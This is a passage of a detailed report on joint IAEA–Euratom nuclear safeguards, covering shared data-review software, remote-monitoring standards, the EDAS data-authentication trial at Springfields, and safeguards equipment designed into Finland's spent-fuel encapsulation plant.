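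The licence avoids a problem that the IAEA has with much of its other software. *The U.S./IAEA Workshop on Software Sustainability for Safeguards Instrumentation* (Pepper, Pickett and colleagues, 2015) reports discussions held in Vienna in May 2014 on keeping such software usable. Laboratories and companies own many of the algorithms, and their licences can keep the IAEA from seeing the source code, even to correct a small fault. Some programs depend on a single developer, and if that person fell ill or died, there could be nobody able to maintain them. If the IAEA modified its own copy of a program, it would also have to manage versions that might diverge, a risk that the joint board reduces for iRAP.

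Workshop participants thought the CRISP partnership came from a unique opportunity for two bodies with similar needs. That makes it a weaker model for organisations that want different things from the data. Euratom also had a working program to offer. Schwalbach, Schoop and colleagues (2015) similarly describe Euratom as sharing most of the results of its wider research with the IAEA or offering them to it.

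The two bodies also divided the testing of iRAP. A group of IAEA inspectors would check that a new release met the agency's requirements, while Euratom would check that it had not broken functions that worked before. This saves effort, but it means the IAEA relies partly on Euratom's tests. If a faulty update made the program underestimate plutonium by 1%, and Euratom's tests missed it, both inspectorates might accept the same wrong result. Running a sample of the original data through a different program would guard against this, and the same check would work for the shared software for reviewing camera pictures.

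By 2018 iRAP drew raw data from radiation monitors, electronic seals and surveillance systems. Smejkal, Alessandrello and colleagues (2018), in *IRAP*, observed that the inspectorates' capacity to collect, store and transfer data had grown much faster than their ability to analyse them. Remote transmission makes this worse unless software removes some of the work, because inspectors can end up spending the time saved on plant visits reviewing data.

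Euratom has recently reduced the work of reviewing video. *How does AI strengthen nuclear safeguards?* (2026), from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes a tool that learns from inspectors which periods of a recording may contain relevant activity. In its example, the tool cut the number of events needing detailed manual review over six months from 700 to 11. The Joint Research Centre, which developed the tool, says it still finds everything that matters, but gives no figure for missed events. Inspectors could test this on the 689 events the tool set aside. If seven were relevant, checking 240 at random would give about a 95% chance of finding at least one. That is far more work than reviewing 11 events, but inspectors would only have to do it occasionally.

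### RAINSTORM and whether the systems fit together

RAINSTORM (Real-time And INtegrated STream-Oriented Remote Monitoring) is the IAEA's set of requirements for how an instrument should hand over its data, which is a different job from that of RADAR and iRAP. The IAEA began remote monitoring in 1997, and the variety of instruments became hard to manage. It started work on common requirements in 2012 and published them in 2013 for all new safeguards instruments capable of remote monitoring (Brunhuber and Morgan, 2014, *Evolution of RAINSTORM*).

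Under these requirements, an instrument delivers data by HTTP, the protocol that web browsers use to fetch pages. HTTP is simple and widely known among programmers. It lets a computer request part of a file, so if a connection drops after 60 of 100 megabytes, the collecting computer can request only the remaining 40. HTTP can also compress data in transit, which helps at sites with slow connections.

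For security, RAINSTORM uses public-key cryptography instead of the older pre-shared keys, which suit joint use badly because they are common secrets. The IAEA chose a hardware token to protect each instrument's private key. The token also does the heavy calculations, so a small detector doesn't need a powerful processor.

By 2014 developers were building or field-testing several instruments to the IAEA's interface standard, including an array of seals and a monitor that measures uranium enrichment while a plant is running. Another was a laser system from the European Commission's research site at Ispra, Italy, that maps surfaces to verify containment. The NGSS camera was also compatible.

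RAINSTORM specifies what data an instrument offers and RADAR collects it, so the two could work together. Euratom would need to add software to RADAR that makes the HTTP requests and checks the certificates. This should be a modest job, because the IAEA published sample programs under a licence that lets others reuse them freely. But this doesn't show that Euratom has done the work, and Finch and colleagues listed the two as separate platforms in 2019, one belonging to each inspectorate. There is firmer evidence that data from the two systems come together at the analysis stage, since iRAP is a joint program that accepts data from many sources.

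A common interface also depends on manufacturers using it. Before the 2014 workshop, the organisers interviewed American vendors and found that most had not heard of RAINSTORM. Pepper and colleagues called this a startling discovery. The interviews covered only one country and took place only about a year after the IAEA published the requirements. But an instrument maker who doesn't know the standard will probably invent another interface, and the inspectorates then have to write and maintain a separate connection for that instrument.

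### The security plan

Because remote connections and threats were both increasing, Stronkhorst and colleagues wanted a policy that would prevent problems as well as respond to them. Their plan starts with a risk assessment of every element of the network, including its technical design, security needs and threats. It then covers how to handle incidents and the lessons staff draw from them.

The inspectorates record the results separately for each remote connection, along with system descriptions, network plans and a list of contacts. A separate assessment makes sense because sites differ. Pictures from one pond are less sensitive than plutonium measurements from a fuel plant, and in an old building engineers may have to run cable through rooms that many people can enter.

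The list of contacts matters because an incident at a shared site could involve both inspectorates, the operator and the national authority. Neither partner may open shared equipment alone, so a Euratom technician who suspected tampering would need to reach the right person in Vienna quickly.

Having two headquarters can also help staff locate a fault. Suppose a day's data fail the signature check in Vienna. If Luxembourg's copy passes, the data were sound when they left the instrument, and something went wrong on the way to Vienna or after they arrived. If both copies fail, the cause is more likely to be at the site, and inspectors may have to visit to examine the seals. This comparison works only if Vienna and Luxembourg received their copies separately.

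Stronkhorst and colleagues considered human interaction to be, in general, the largest security risk in industrial monitoring systems. Their abstract gives no count of incidents at European nuclear sites to support this, but it is plausible, because breaking a modern cipher is extremely difficult, whereas a technician can plug in an infected laptop, leave a default password in place or copy a key to the wrong computer.

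Some technical choices reduce this risk. If the private key is stored on a hardware token, an employee cannot accidentally email it. Remote transmission also gives people fewer reasons to open cabinets at the plant. But administrators who can log in from Luxembourg or Vienna can quickly repeat a mistake at many sites, so the inspectorates have to limit what each administrator can do and keep a record of what they do.

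### Use of remote transmission

The IAEA's annual worldwide figures include the European sites but do not list them separately. Some of the 2023 totals differ from the 2021 totals.

| IAEA safeguards worldwide | 2021 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Facilities monitored by remote transmission | 148 | 165 |
| Verifications in the field | 3,042 | 3,136 |
| Days in the field | 14,649 | 14,302 |
| Surveillance cameras | 1,378 | 1,376 |

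The number of facilities with remote transmission rose 11%, while days in the field fell 2%. The fall may have little to do with remote transmission, since pandemic restrictions still affected the work in 2021. In 2022 the IAEA received more than 1,790 data streams from 32 states, which suggests about a dozen per facility.

The IAEA estimated that remote monitoring avoided about 277 person-days of inspection in 2010, less than a quarter of its yearly effort under the Euratom agreement after the 1992 reform. The estimate depends on how many inspections the agency thinks it would otherwise have made.

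The Covid-19 pandemic made the connections more valuable. IAEA inspectors spent 2,136 days in quarantine in 2021, and some had to drive across Europe to reach plants. At sites that could transmit data, headquarters could keep watching nuclear material between visits. Remote transmission also helped the IAEA maintain continuity of knowledge at Ukrainian plants after Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022. But someone still has to visit a site to weigh a container, take a sample or replace a failed battery.

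States must permit any transmission from the NGSS, and both they and operators have reasons to be cautious. Some operator data are proprietary or sensitive, as Finch and colleagues note, and frequent measurements at a fuel plant could reveal how fast it is working. Encryption protects this information from outsiders but not from the inspectorates. A plant's security staff may also dislike any new outside connection. Keeping the inspectors' network separate from the plant's computers addresses much of that concern, because an intruder who got in through the link could not reach the systems that run the plant.

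Daily transfers are fast enough to verify that spent fuel is still in a pond, because the IAEA usually aims to detect a diversion of spent fuel within three months. They are too slow when an operator is waiting for clearance to weld a disposal canister shut. The two inspectorates are therefore developing a near real time system for Finland's disposal plant, described in *Near Real Time System (NRTS) for Safeguards Data Evaluation* (Alessandrello, Ariciogullari et al., 2024).

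### What a statistical test found

A regression analysis published in 2024 tested whether remote transmission had reduced inspection effort worldwide. It estimated how the IAEA's total person-days of inspection each year from 1980 to 2022 varied with each of three factors while the others stayed constant: the number of remote data streams, the number of states under integrated safeguards, and member states' voluntary funding. It also controlled for the calendar year, the amount of nuclear material, and the numbers of facilities, of enrichment and reprocessing plants, and of additional protocols in force.

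Each additional state under integrated safeguards was associated with about 176 fewer person-days a year. Each additional data stream was associated with an increase of about 2.5 person-days, rather than the predicted decrease. Voluntary funding made no detectable difference. Removing the weaker variables one by one eliminated remote transmission, leaving only integrated safeguards, additional protocols and the year.

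A second set of models used the number of inspections as the outcome instead of person-days. With all variables included, none of the three innovations had a statistically significant effect. Remote transmission was again associated with slightly more inspections only when the analysis left out the workload measures, and those models explained little of the variation.

These results are poor evidence that remote transmission creates work. Inspectors may use the time they save for other tasks, or the IAEA may install connections where there is most to inspect. For example, a large new plant might need 250 person-days of inspection a year without remote transmission and 200 with it. The worldwide figures would then show more data streams and 200 extra person-days, even though the connection had saved 50.

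The estimates are also too large to take literally. At 2.5 person-days each, 1,790 streams would add almost 4,500 person-days a year. At 176 person-days each, the 69 states under integrated safeguards in 2022 would save about 12,000, close to the IAEA's entire 14,302 days in the field in 2023. Many states have too little nuclear material for savings on that scale. Additional protocols were estimated to add about as many days as integrated safeguards saved. Since a state needs an additional protocol before it can come under integrated safeguards, the numbers of states with each tend to rise together, which makes their effects hard to separate by regression.

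The data were also thin, with at most 43 years of observations for eight variables, nearly all of which grew over time. The IAEA reported remote monitoring sometimes by facility, sometimes by state and sometimes by individual system. The analysis filled isolated gaps with the average of the years on either side. Person-days include only time in the plant, so they exclude the review work that remote transmission moves to headquarters.

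A better test of the European network would follow the same plants before and after the inspectorates connected them, and compare them with similar unconnected plants. It would count the hours of both inspectorates, including those spent in the review rooms. Worldwide totals can't show whether a connection that saved the IAEA a visit also saved Euratom one.

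## The trial at Springfields of copying an operator's instrument data

Some of the most useful measurements in a nuclear plant come from the operator's own instruments. A fuel plant weighs the containers of uranium that arrive and leave, and its scales are usually accurate because the plant's accounts depend on them. But a scale typically sends its reading down a cable as a few unprotected characters. Anyone with access to the cable, or to the computer at the end of it, could change a reading from 2,900 kg to 2,800 kg before an inspector saw it.

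Ross, Baldwin and colleagues proposed leaving the operator's instrument in place and giving the inspectorate a protected copy of its signal, because there is often no room for a second scale or no safe way to reach one (*Verifiable Process Monitoring Through Enhanced Data Authentication*, 2010). They called this the Enhanced Data Authentication System (EDAS).

Sandia National Laboratories developed EDAS with Euratom's inspectorate and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, under a research agreement between Euratom and the US Department of Energy. The partners drafted the first plan in 2006 and demonstrated a prototype in April 2010 at the Centre's site in Ispra, with IAEA representatives watching. For the field trial, they chose the Springfields fuel plant near Preston in England, which Westinghouse operated. Most published accounts of the project come from its developers, chiefly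 Maikael Thomas of Sandia.

### A small box in the cable

The trial version was a plastic box measuring 9.5 by 6 by 4 centimetres, with a connector at each end. To install it, a technician unplugs the cable between the instrument and the plant's computer and plugs the box in between. In the design described in *Prototype Hardware and Software for the Secure Branching of Facility Instrumentation* (Thomas, Baldwin and colleagues, 2014), the operator's wires run straight through the box from one connector to the other, and a resistor on each wire leads to a receiver. The receiver converts the changing voltage to ones and zeros and passes them across an electrical barrier to a cheap commercial computer the size of a credit card.

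That computer gathers the bytes into packets. It adds the time, the box's identity, the direction the data were travelling and a packet number to each packet, then signs and encrypts it and sends it to the inspectors' computer. It copies traffic in both directions, because the plant may send commands to an instrument as well as receive readings from it.

EDAS groups the bytes into packets without interpreting them. A barcode scanner sends a short burst and then stops, whereas a laser rangefinder may send data continuously, so engineers set a time limit and a size limit that determine when EDAS closes one packet and starts the next. Software at the other end interprets the packets. At Springfields this was RADAR, Euratom's system for collecting measurement data.

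Ross and colleagues preferred public-key signatures, which both the operator and the inspectors can check but neither can forge. In a dispute, the operator therefore could not disown a signed reading.

### The operator's objections

An operator has little to gain from an inspectorate's device in a cable that the plant depends on. Ross and colleagues acknowledged that the operator could not risk a malfunction and that the inspectorate could not risk being liable for one. Their prototype did not resolve these risks, because it used an ordinary splitter cable, which Thomas (2012), in *Enhanced Data Authentication System (EDAS)*, marked "not 'Fail Safe'".

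In June 2012 the partners worked out the operator's requirements at Springfields, which are listed in *Enhanced Data Authentication System* (Thomas, Baldwin and colleagues, 2013). The box must never drop, delay or alter the operator's data, even if it breaks or loses power. Inspectors must be unable to send anything back through it to the instrument. The box must comply with whatever standards apply to the instrument, and the operator must be able to remove it from the line at any time, for any reason.

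The designers used the through-wires and the one-way barrier to address most of this. If the box loses power, the operator's signal still passes along the wires. When the engineers short-circuited the receiver, the signal was still readable on the plant's side. A worker can bypass the box by unplugging both cables and joining them. The remaining hazard is that the box adds connectors to the line, and a loose one would interrupt the signal.

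Sandia tested these properties with simulated instrument traffic at speeds from 300 to 115,200 bits per second. It sent the same data with the box attached, removed and switched off, and compared the results. It also tried to push data backwards from the box into the operator's line. The Joint Research Centre ran the electrical safety tests, including short circuits, moisture and surges, partly so that a European operator would have an assessment from someone other than the developer. *Testing the Enhanced Data Authentication System (EDAS)* (Thomas, Baldwin and colleagues, 2014) reported that the prototypes had passed every test.

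These tests make an accident less likely, but they don't establish who would pay for one. If a production line stopped the day after an inspectorate installed its box, the operator might blame the box whatever the laboratory had found. The operator's right to bypass the box helps, because the plant can restore its original wiring within minutes and see whether the fault persists. An operator would still be wise to agree on liability in writing before installation.

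Protecting the operator's signal also limits the accuracy of the copy. Two devices on a serial cable keep time with separate clocks, which drift, so a receiver can occasionally misread a bit. In the standard character code, a single wrong bit can turn P into Q, which could identify the wrong container, or 2 into 6, which could add 400 kg to a weight. Some newer connections detect such errors and request the data again, but the copying device may only receive, so it cannot request a repeat. The receiver's manufacturer put the chance of an error at far below 1% even in the worst conditions, and months of testing never produced one. Thomas and colleagues left inspectorates and operators to negotiate the balance between protecting the signal and copying it accurately.

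The problem of commercial secrecy is harder to solve with electronics, because the inspectorate itself learns more than it would from occasional visits. From several months of barcodes and weights, it could work out how much uranium the plant processes in a month, how long each container stays and how many are on site, all of which would be useful to a competitor. The designers accepted that operators might consider such combined information sensitive, and one purpose of the trial was to find out what inspectors could infer.

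Thomas's 2012 list also includes a requirement, this one in the inspectors' favour, that the operator should not be able to tell whether the copying is working. Encryption cannot guarantee this, because someone watching the cable can see whether packets are passing even without reading them.

### Nine months at the cylinder portal

The partners first planned to connect EDAS to a station that weighed drums of uranium dioxide, and to run the trial in 2013. They eventually chose a portal where cylinders of uranium hexafluoride, the form in which enrichment plants ship uranium to fuel manufacturers, entered and left the plant. One box copied the signal from a barcode scanner that identified each cylinder, and another copied the weight. Both sent their data over USB cables to a Euratom computer with a backup battery. The team could normally reach the equipment only during Euratom's inspections,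 a few days each month.

The trial ran from March to November 2015. *Field Trial of the Enhanced Data Authentication System (EDAS)* (Thomas, Hymel and colleagues, 2017) reports that the boxes copied 698 barcode events and 663 weighing events, and that every one matched the operator's records. Euratom called the trial a full success, and the operator was satisfied that the boxes had not interfered with the plant.

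There were no errors in 1,361 events, so the true error rate is unlikely to be above about 0.2% per event, if errors occur independently. There were only about five events a day, so the trial is better evidence that the boxes could run for months in a working plant than that they could handle a busy instrument. There were 35 more barcode events than weighing events. Since the copies matched the operator's records, the difference probably came from how the plant worked, for instance from workers scanning a cylinder twice, but an inspector would need the operator to explain it.

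The trial also exposed several weaknesses. *EDAS Technology and Commercialization* (Hymel and Thomas, 2016) describes them and the changes in the next version.

| Weakness in the trial version | Consequence for inspectors | Change in the next version |
|---|---|---|
| The clock reset when the box lost power | Barcode and weight records might no longer line up | Battery-backed clock that drifts by less than three minutes a year |
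| The box could not detect an unplugged operator cable | A bypassed box looked like an idle instrument | Sends a message when the cable is disconnected |
| It did not monitor unused wires in the cable | Data could pass on a wire it wasn't copying | Reports any activity on those wires |
| It had no tamper-indicating enclosure | An intruder could open it and might extract the signing key | Erases the key in about 50 microseconds if it detects tampering |
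| Its cryptography needed improvement | An attacker on the link might interfere with the exchange of keys | Dedicated cryptographic chip and an authenticated key exchange |

The inability to detect an unplugged cable is the most awkward limitation, because the operator had asked for the right to unplug it. The boxes drew power from the inspectors' computer and regularly sent a message to show that they were running, so a box that the operator had bypassed would have kept sending that message with no sign of the disconnection. Once the box can report the disconnection, the operator can still unplug the cable, but the inspectors will know that it has been unplugged.

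The trial could not test whether EDAS would withstand a dishonest operator, because the prototype was in a plastic box with no tamper-indicating enclosure, and an operator would have had months to tamper with it while the inspectors were away. Euratom's verdict covered the security of the data, but for these prototypes that can only mean the security of the connection that carried the data after the box had signed them.

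### One cylinder on the scale

The weights in this example are invented. A lorry delivers a full cylinder to the portal, and a worker scans its barcode. The first EDAS box copies the number, signs it and sends it to the inspectors' computer. A crane then lowers the cylinder onto the scale.

The scale sends its measurements continuously to a weighing terminal beside it, which displays the weight. When the plant's system requests the current reading, the terminal sends "2,900 kg". The second box sits on the terminal's output, so it copies this message but not the continuous signal from the scale. The inspectors' computer decrypts both records and checks their signatures, and RADAR can match them by time.

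An inspector can't tell from one weighing whether the cylinder is arriving or leaving, whether it is full, or even what is on the scale. Six weeks later the same barcode appears again, and the recorded weight is 650 kg. The inspector can now infer that the cylinder came in full and went out empty, delivering 2,250 kg of uranium hexafluoride. Uranium makes up about 67.6% of that by weight, so the plant received about 1,520 kg of uranium. If the operator declared 1,400 kg, the inspector would have a signed record to set against the declaration.

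### Where the proof stops

A valid signature shows that the box copied these bytes at the branch point and that nobody has changed them since. If the operator later altered the weight in its accounts, the copy would expose the change.

The signature does not show that the weight was right. If someone adjusted the scale to read 1% low, the full cylinder would register as 2,871 kg and the empty one as 643.5 kg, giving 2,227.5 kg of uranium hexafluoride. EDAS would sign both false readings, and the accounts would omit about 15 kg of uranium. At 4% enrichment, an operator would need to do this with more than 120 cylinders to gather 75 kg of uranium-235, the amount the IAEA counts as significant in low-enriched uranium. A scale that read exactly 10 kg low every time would not affect the result, because the error would cancel when the inspector subtracted one weight from the other.

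The choice of branch point widens the gap. Ross and colleagues wanted the box as close to the sensor as possible, connected by a short cable in a protective conduit that would show tampering. At Springfields, the partners and the operator agreed to branch the data at the output of the weighing terminal. The operator still controlled everything before that point, including the terminal's settings. If a worker weighed a cylinder but the plant's system never requested the result, the inspectors would receive nothing. An intruder could also replace the terminal with a device that sent plausible numbers, which EDAS would still sign.

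Inspectors also have to interpret the numbers. Thomas and colleagues gave an exaggerated example in their 2013 paper: an inspector reads "on" and "off" perfectly, but the operator has privately agreed to use each word to mean its opposite.

Inspectors can deal with some of this by putting a known weight on the scale at each visit. The IAEA also has a load-cell system for weighing such cylinders, which Finch and colleagues list among existing equipment, and a few weighings on it would reveal an error of 1%. Inspectors can also check the enrichment plant's records, which would list a heavier delivery. Thomas later suggested using EDAS to monitor the configuration ports of safeguards instruments, to catch anyone changing their settings. The same idea might work on an operator's weighing terminal, but it would not detect tampering with the scale itself.

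EDAS also cannot follow the rule that an operator must declare before seeing the inspectorate's reading, because that reading comes from the operator's own instrument. A declaration taken from a faulty scale will always match the copied data. *Function and Purpose of EDAS in a Safeguards Context* (Thomas, 2016) therefore describes the system as a complement to independent instruments, not a replacement for them. It gives inspectors more data about the plant and a record to consult when their own instrument fails or produces an odd result.

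### Why it remained a prototype

The hardware was cheap, with components costing about $270 per box for the trial version and about $370 for its successor, according to Hymel and Thomas's figures for a batch of ten. These figures exclude the inspectors' computer, the installation and the vulnerability assessment that the IAEA would require before it relied on a shared instrument. In December 2016 a vendor was evaluating EDAS under a test licence, and Sandia hoped to grant a manufacturing licence next. The company that runs Sandia later obtained a US patent, *Non-intrusive data authentication systems and methods*.

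In 2019 Finch and colleagues still described EDAS as field tested at Springfields, and no public record shows that Euratom or the IAEA has put it into routine use. Nobody involved has published a reason. There was demand in principle, since the IAEA's research plan for 2012–2023 gave high urgency to finding secure ways to use operators' instruments.

The most likely explanation is that the benefit was too small to justify the effort. An inspectorate that installs EDAS still needs an independent measurement, so it saves less than it would by sharing an instrument that both sides can trust from the sensor onwards. It also has to negotiate a branch point with each operator and learn how each plant's instruments format their data. The improved version would have needed another trial, and the United Kingdom, where the partners had a willing operator, later left Euratom.

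EDAS might have been easier to justify for sharing data between the two inspectorates. Thomas lists this as a possible use, in which one inspectorate's instrument would supply a signed copy of its data to the other. Neither would then depend on the operator's calibration, but the inspectorate receiving the copy would still have to make sure that its partner had installed and calibrated the sensor properly.

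## Shared equipment designed into Finland's spent-fuel disposal plant

Inspectors can usually make up for a gap in their evidence. If the camera above a storage pond fails, for example, they can measure the fuel again. But once workers have welded spent fuel into a canister for final disposal, inspectors can't see it or put an instrument beside it, and the operator would have to cut the canister open for a new measurement. After workers have buried the canister and backfilled the tunnel, reaching it is no longer practical.

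*Safeguards by Design at the Encapsulation Plant in Finland* (Ingegneri, Zein and colleagues, 2014) explains that inspectors need a final check of the fuel before encapsulation, and measures to ensure that nobody diverts any of it during the process. The evidence the IAEA and Euratom hold when a canister goes underground has to satisfy both of them permanently.

Even one canister matters for safeguards because it would hold perhaps 15 to 20 kg of plutonium, about two of the IAEA's significant quantities. The licence for Finland's repository covers 6,500 tonnes of uranium in about 3,300 canisters, or roughly 2 tonnes each, and spent fuel from power reactors typically contains a little under 1% plutonium.

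### The plant at Olkiluoto

The energy companies TVO and Fortum own Posiva, which will bury the spent fuel from their reactors at Loviisa and on Olkiluoto, an island in western Finland. The fuel will travel from interim storage to the encapsulation plant in a heavy cask, which will dock with a handling cell. There, according to World Nuclear News' *Fuel drying system at Finnish encapsulation plant commissioned*, the fuel will leave water for the first time since it entered the reactor. Machines will dry the assemblies (bundles of fuel rods) and load them into canisters of copper and cast iron. After welding, the canisters will go down a shaft to tunnels 400 to 450 metres below ground, where Posiva will place them in holes lined with bentonite, a clay that swells when wet.

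Posiva, the operator, must declare what fuel it receives and where that fuel goes. Euratom and the IAEA verify the declarations, each for its own purposes. STUK, Finland's radiation and nuclear safety authority, reviews the facility's safety. Before construction, it also assessed Posiva's safeguards arrangements and found them sufficient (STUK, 2015). The four bodies were working out their roles by 2002, when *Preliminary concept for safeguarding spent fuel encapsulation plant in Olkiluoto, Finland* (Rautjärvi, Tiitta and Saarinen) included a chapter on the subject.

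STUK supervises Posiva, but like Japan's regulator at J-MOX, it is also part of the state whose declarations the IAEA verifies. STUK staff helped write the 2014 paper on the plant's requirements, and they develop and test instruments for measuring the fuel. Shipping records also need caution. Inspectors can normally compare what one company shipped with what another received, but agreement between those records is weaker evidence here because the companies shipping the fuel own Posiva.

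### The last measurement of the fuel

Two instruments developed for this task use the radiation that the fuel itself emits. Rimppi (2025) explained both on behalf of STUK in *Non-Destructive Assay of Spent Nuclear Fuel Prior to Geological Disposal in Finland*.

Passive gamma emission tomography (PGET) makes a cross-sectional image of the assembly, much as a hospital scanner does of a patient. Detectors record gamma rays from many angles, and software works out where they came from. The main measurement uses gamma rays with energies between 650 and 700 kiloelectronvolts (keV), which includes the 662 keV gamma rays emitted after the decay of caesium-137, a common fission product. The software also estimates how much radiation the rods absorb, because gamma rays from rods near the centre pass through several others before reaching the detectors. It then classifies each position in the assembly.

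An empty position may be part of the assembly's design rather than a sign that somebody removed a rod. Some assemblies contain water channels, dummy rods or rods that extend only part of the way up. One of Rimppi's examples uses images at seven heights, 2 cm apart. If a rod appears in the lower images but not the upper ones, an analyst can recognise it as a partial-length rod and check this against the declared design. Analysts therefore need to know the fuel types well.

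Passive neutron albedo reactivity (PNAR) tests whether the assembly still contains fissile material, meaning material in which slow neutrons can cause fission. Spent fuel emits neutrons. Water or polyethylene around the assembly slows some of them and reflects them back, where they split more atoms and release more neutrons. The instrument counts fast neutrons, first with this reflection and then with a cadmium liner that suppresses it. The result is

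PNAR ratio = count rate without the liner / count rate with the liner.

Rimppi gives 0.97 as the theoretical ratio for fuel that produces no extra neutrons in this way. If the rate were 172,000 without the liner and 164,000 with it (invented figures within the range she plots), the ratio would be about 1.05. A count of that size has a random error of about 0.25%, so the difference between 1.05 and 0.97 is more than 20 times what chance would explain.

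Random error is therefore not the main difficulty. Rimppi considers it easy to tell whether fissile material is present but harder to say how much. The ratio depends on the fuel's type, its original enrichment, how much energy it has produced, how long it has cooled and even the assembly's former position in the reactor core. Few experimental data show which of these matter most. STUK's results include assemblies with less than 2% initial enrichment and further measurements taken in 2024 and 2025 at a slightly different height.

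The instruments detect different kinds of deception. If somebody replaced one rod in a hundred with a steel dummy, the neutron ratio might hardly change, but the image should show a cold position. An assembly that contained caesium but no fissile material could produce a convincing image, but its neutron ratio would be close to 0.97. Rimppi's real examples are evidence that the methods work, but inspectors would also need to know how often the instruments fail to detect a missing rod, especially near the centre of the assembly.

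Nobody can repeat the measurement once the fuel is buried, so each inspectorate has a strong reason to keep the signed raw data as well as the finished image. If software improves, both could reanalyse the data for fuel that Posiva buried decades earlier. With only the image, they would have to rely on the judgement of whoever processed it.

### Who specified the equipment

After the last measurement, cameras, seals and radiation monitors have to track the fuel until it is underground. If each canister had a one-in-a-thousand chance of an unexplained gap in its record, the chance of at least one gap across 3,300 canisters would be about 96%. A second, independent device with the same failure rate would cut this to about 0.3%. The near-real-time system that the two inspectorates are developing for the plant should help them find such gaps before workers weld the lid.

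The IAEA and Euratom jointly defined technical requirements so that Posiva could include them in the plant's design. According to *Advancing Nuclear Safeguards* (2023), published by the European safeguards research association ESARDA, an ESARDA working group met at Olkiluoto in September 2023. The group heard there about the installation of infrastructure that both inspectorates had designed. Public accounts identify who specified much of the equipment, but not who bought, owns or maintains each item.

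| Item | Who specified or developed it | Ownership, upkeep and data |
|---|---|---|
| PGET | STUK and Euratom staff were among the authors of a 2014 paper on a prototype | Unpublished for the plant; STUK has analysed test images |
| PNAR | STUK has worked on it with the Helsinki Institute of Physics | Unpublished for the plant; STUK has analysed test results |
| Cameras and seals | Presumably both inspectorates; models unpublished, though NGSS cameras are likely | Unpublished; at other shared sites both headquarters receive data |
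| Radiation monitors | Presumably both inspectorates | Unpublished; sharing between them is likely |
| Cabling and other infrastructure | Both inspectorates | Part of Posiva's building; who paid is unpublished |
| Seismic monitoring and excavation records | Published accounts do not name one body | Also used for site safety and security; who receives the raw data is unpublished |

The last row covers measures that began with the excavation. *Implementation of Safety, Security and Safeguards in the Finnish Encapsulation plant*, by Lahti and Mustonen of Posiva, describes them. Careful records of the excavated spaces show whether the tunnels match the declared design, and seismic monitoring can reveal other work that might breach the surrounding rock. An undeclared tunnel would be the obvious route to buried fuel, so these measures help make the rock part of the containment. Posiva benefits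 from the same information, so the inspectorates need a copy that Posiva cannot edit.

Ownership matters more here than at most plants because the equipment will need replacing many times. If a shared camera has no clear owner, it may work well for ten years, but the IAEA, Euratom and Posiva may then argue over its replacement.

### A licence but no fuel yet

In October 2025 Rimppi reported that the safeguards concept and measurement methods were ready and that most of the safeguards equipment was installed. Posiva had also completed a trial run of the encapsulation plant. The run used non-radioactive test elements and showed that some equipment needed adjustment, according to World Nuclear News' *Trial run at Finnish encapsulation plant completed*. Such a trial can test cranes, cameras and seals, but not instruments that rely on the fuel's radiation.

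On 22 October 2026 Posiva announced that the government had granted its operating licence (eNCA, *Finland grants licence for world's first nuclear waste repository*, 2026). Posiva cannot start operating until STUK has inspected the facility, and the company gave no detailed schedule for start-up (World Nuclear News, *Posiva given go-ahead to operate Finnish used fuel repository*, 2026). In August it had hoped to be ready by the end of the year, which its chief executive called an "ambitious goal" (Nuclear News, *Onkalo SNF repository passes safety assessment*, 2026).

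World Nuclear News' *Posiva completes test transport at encapsulation plant* (2026), published on 24 November, reports that Posiva next brought the transfer cask, without fuel, about three kilometres to the plant and docked it to the handling cell. Posiva planned another test with the cask, at a date not yet set, to try the machine that will move the fuel. Olkiluoto is good evidence that two inspectorates can get their requirements into a building, but it has not yet provided any evidence of how their equipment performs with real fuel.

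### Cranes and transporters as sensors

In their 2019 study, Finch and colleagues at Sandia considered a plant based on Sweden's design and proposed monitoring the fuel with equipment the operator needs anyway. Hoists and cranes lift the fuel assemblies and canisters, and automatic vehicles carry the canisters between stations for lidding, welding, testing and cleaning. If the operator shared data from this equipment, inspectors could match each weight to a direction of movement and follow the fuel through the plant almost in real time.

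For example, a crane might register 300 kg as it lifts an assembly, carry the load towards a canister and return empty. Twelve such trips should match a declaration that the canister holds twelve assemblies. A loaded trip in the opposite direction would need an explanation. Finch and colleagues suggest that monitoring the crane this way could reduce inspections and quickly reveal misuse of the plant.

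Weight is more useful for tracking whole assemblies than for checking their contents. In an invented but realistic example, a crane accurate to 1% would weigh a 300 kg assembly to within 3 kg, about the weight of one rod in a hundred-rod assembly. A vehicle weighing a 25-tonne canister with the same accuracy could be off by 250 kg, nearly the weight of a whole assembly. Inspectors would therefore want weights from the crane that loads the canister, and could use the vehicle mainly to establish when and where the canister went. Neither would detect a dummy rod of the right weight, so the crane data could not replace PGET.

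Secrecy should be less of an obstacle than it was at Springfields, where EDAS copied the operator's weights and barcodes. Finch and colleagues judged that the weights and movements in an encapsulation plant are unlikely to be sensitive. The plant has no secret process to protect, and the number of canisters is public. But the operator would still control the cranes and their calibration, so the IAEA's usual conditions for sharing an instrument would apply.

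The idea is a proposal, and no public account shows the inspectorates using Posiva's cranes this way. Adding an authenticated output late would also be hard. At least one crane at the Finnish plant has a formal safety classification, according to World Nuclear News' *Finnish fuel encapsulation plant enters installation phase*. Engineers modifying such a crane would have to show that the change could not affect its safe operation. If the designers had included the output from the beginning, one review could have covered it and the crane together.

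### What early design can and cannot save

Safeguards planning began long before construction. Honkamaa and Kukkola's *Description of Finnish Spent Fuel Encapsulation Plant and Encapsulation Process* covered Posiva's first plans, most details of which could still change, so that the IAEA could begin planning. By 2014, the inspectorates were defining their requirements, before the government granted the construction licence in November 2015. Builders started on the encapsulation plant in September 2019, so the inspectorates had several years when cable routes and camera positions existed only on drawings.

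Designing the equipment in early probably helps most in the handling cell. Once spent fuel has contaminated the cell, workers cutting a new cable route through its shielding will be exposed to radiation and may have to stop production. Nobody has published how much early design saved at Olkiluoto, and the best case for it comes from people who took part in the work. But the experience at Rokkasho also supports early design, and the physical argument for it is strong.

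Posiva's own changes give some idea of how much delay late alterations can cause. The ministry first asked for STUK's opinion on the operating licence by the end of 2023, then extended the deadline to the end of 2024, the end of 2025 and finally June 2026 (World Nuclear News, *Further delay in Finnish repository licence review*). Posiva had changed its plans and had to update its documents, which slowed the review (World Nuclear News, *Finnish regulator on track for repository decision by year-end*). STUK explained in its *Statement on the operating licence for a nuclear waste final disposal* that Posiva had to describe even the smallest changes in detail. These changes concerned the disposal systems and long-term safety, so the delay is not evidence of a problem with safeguards equipment. But a late camera mount or cable would go through the same slow process if it affected a system that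 STUK had already reviewed.

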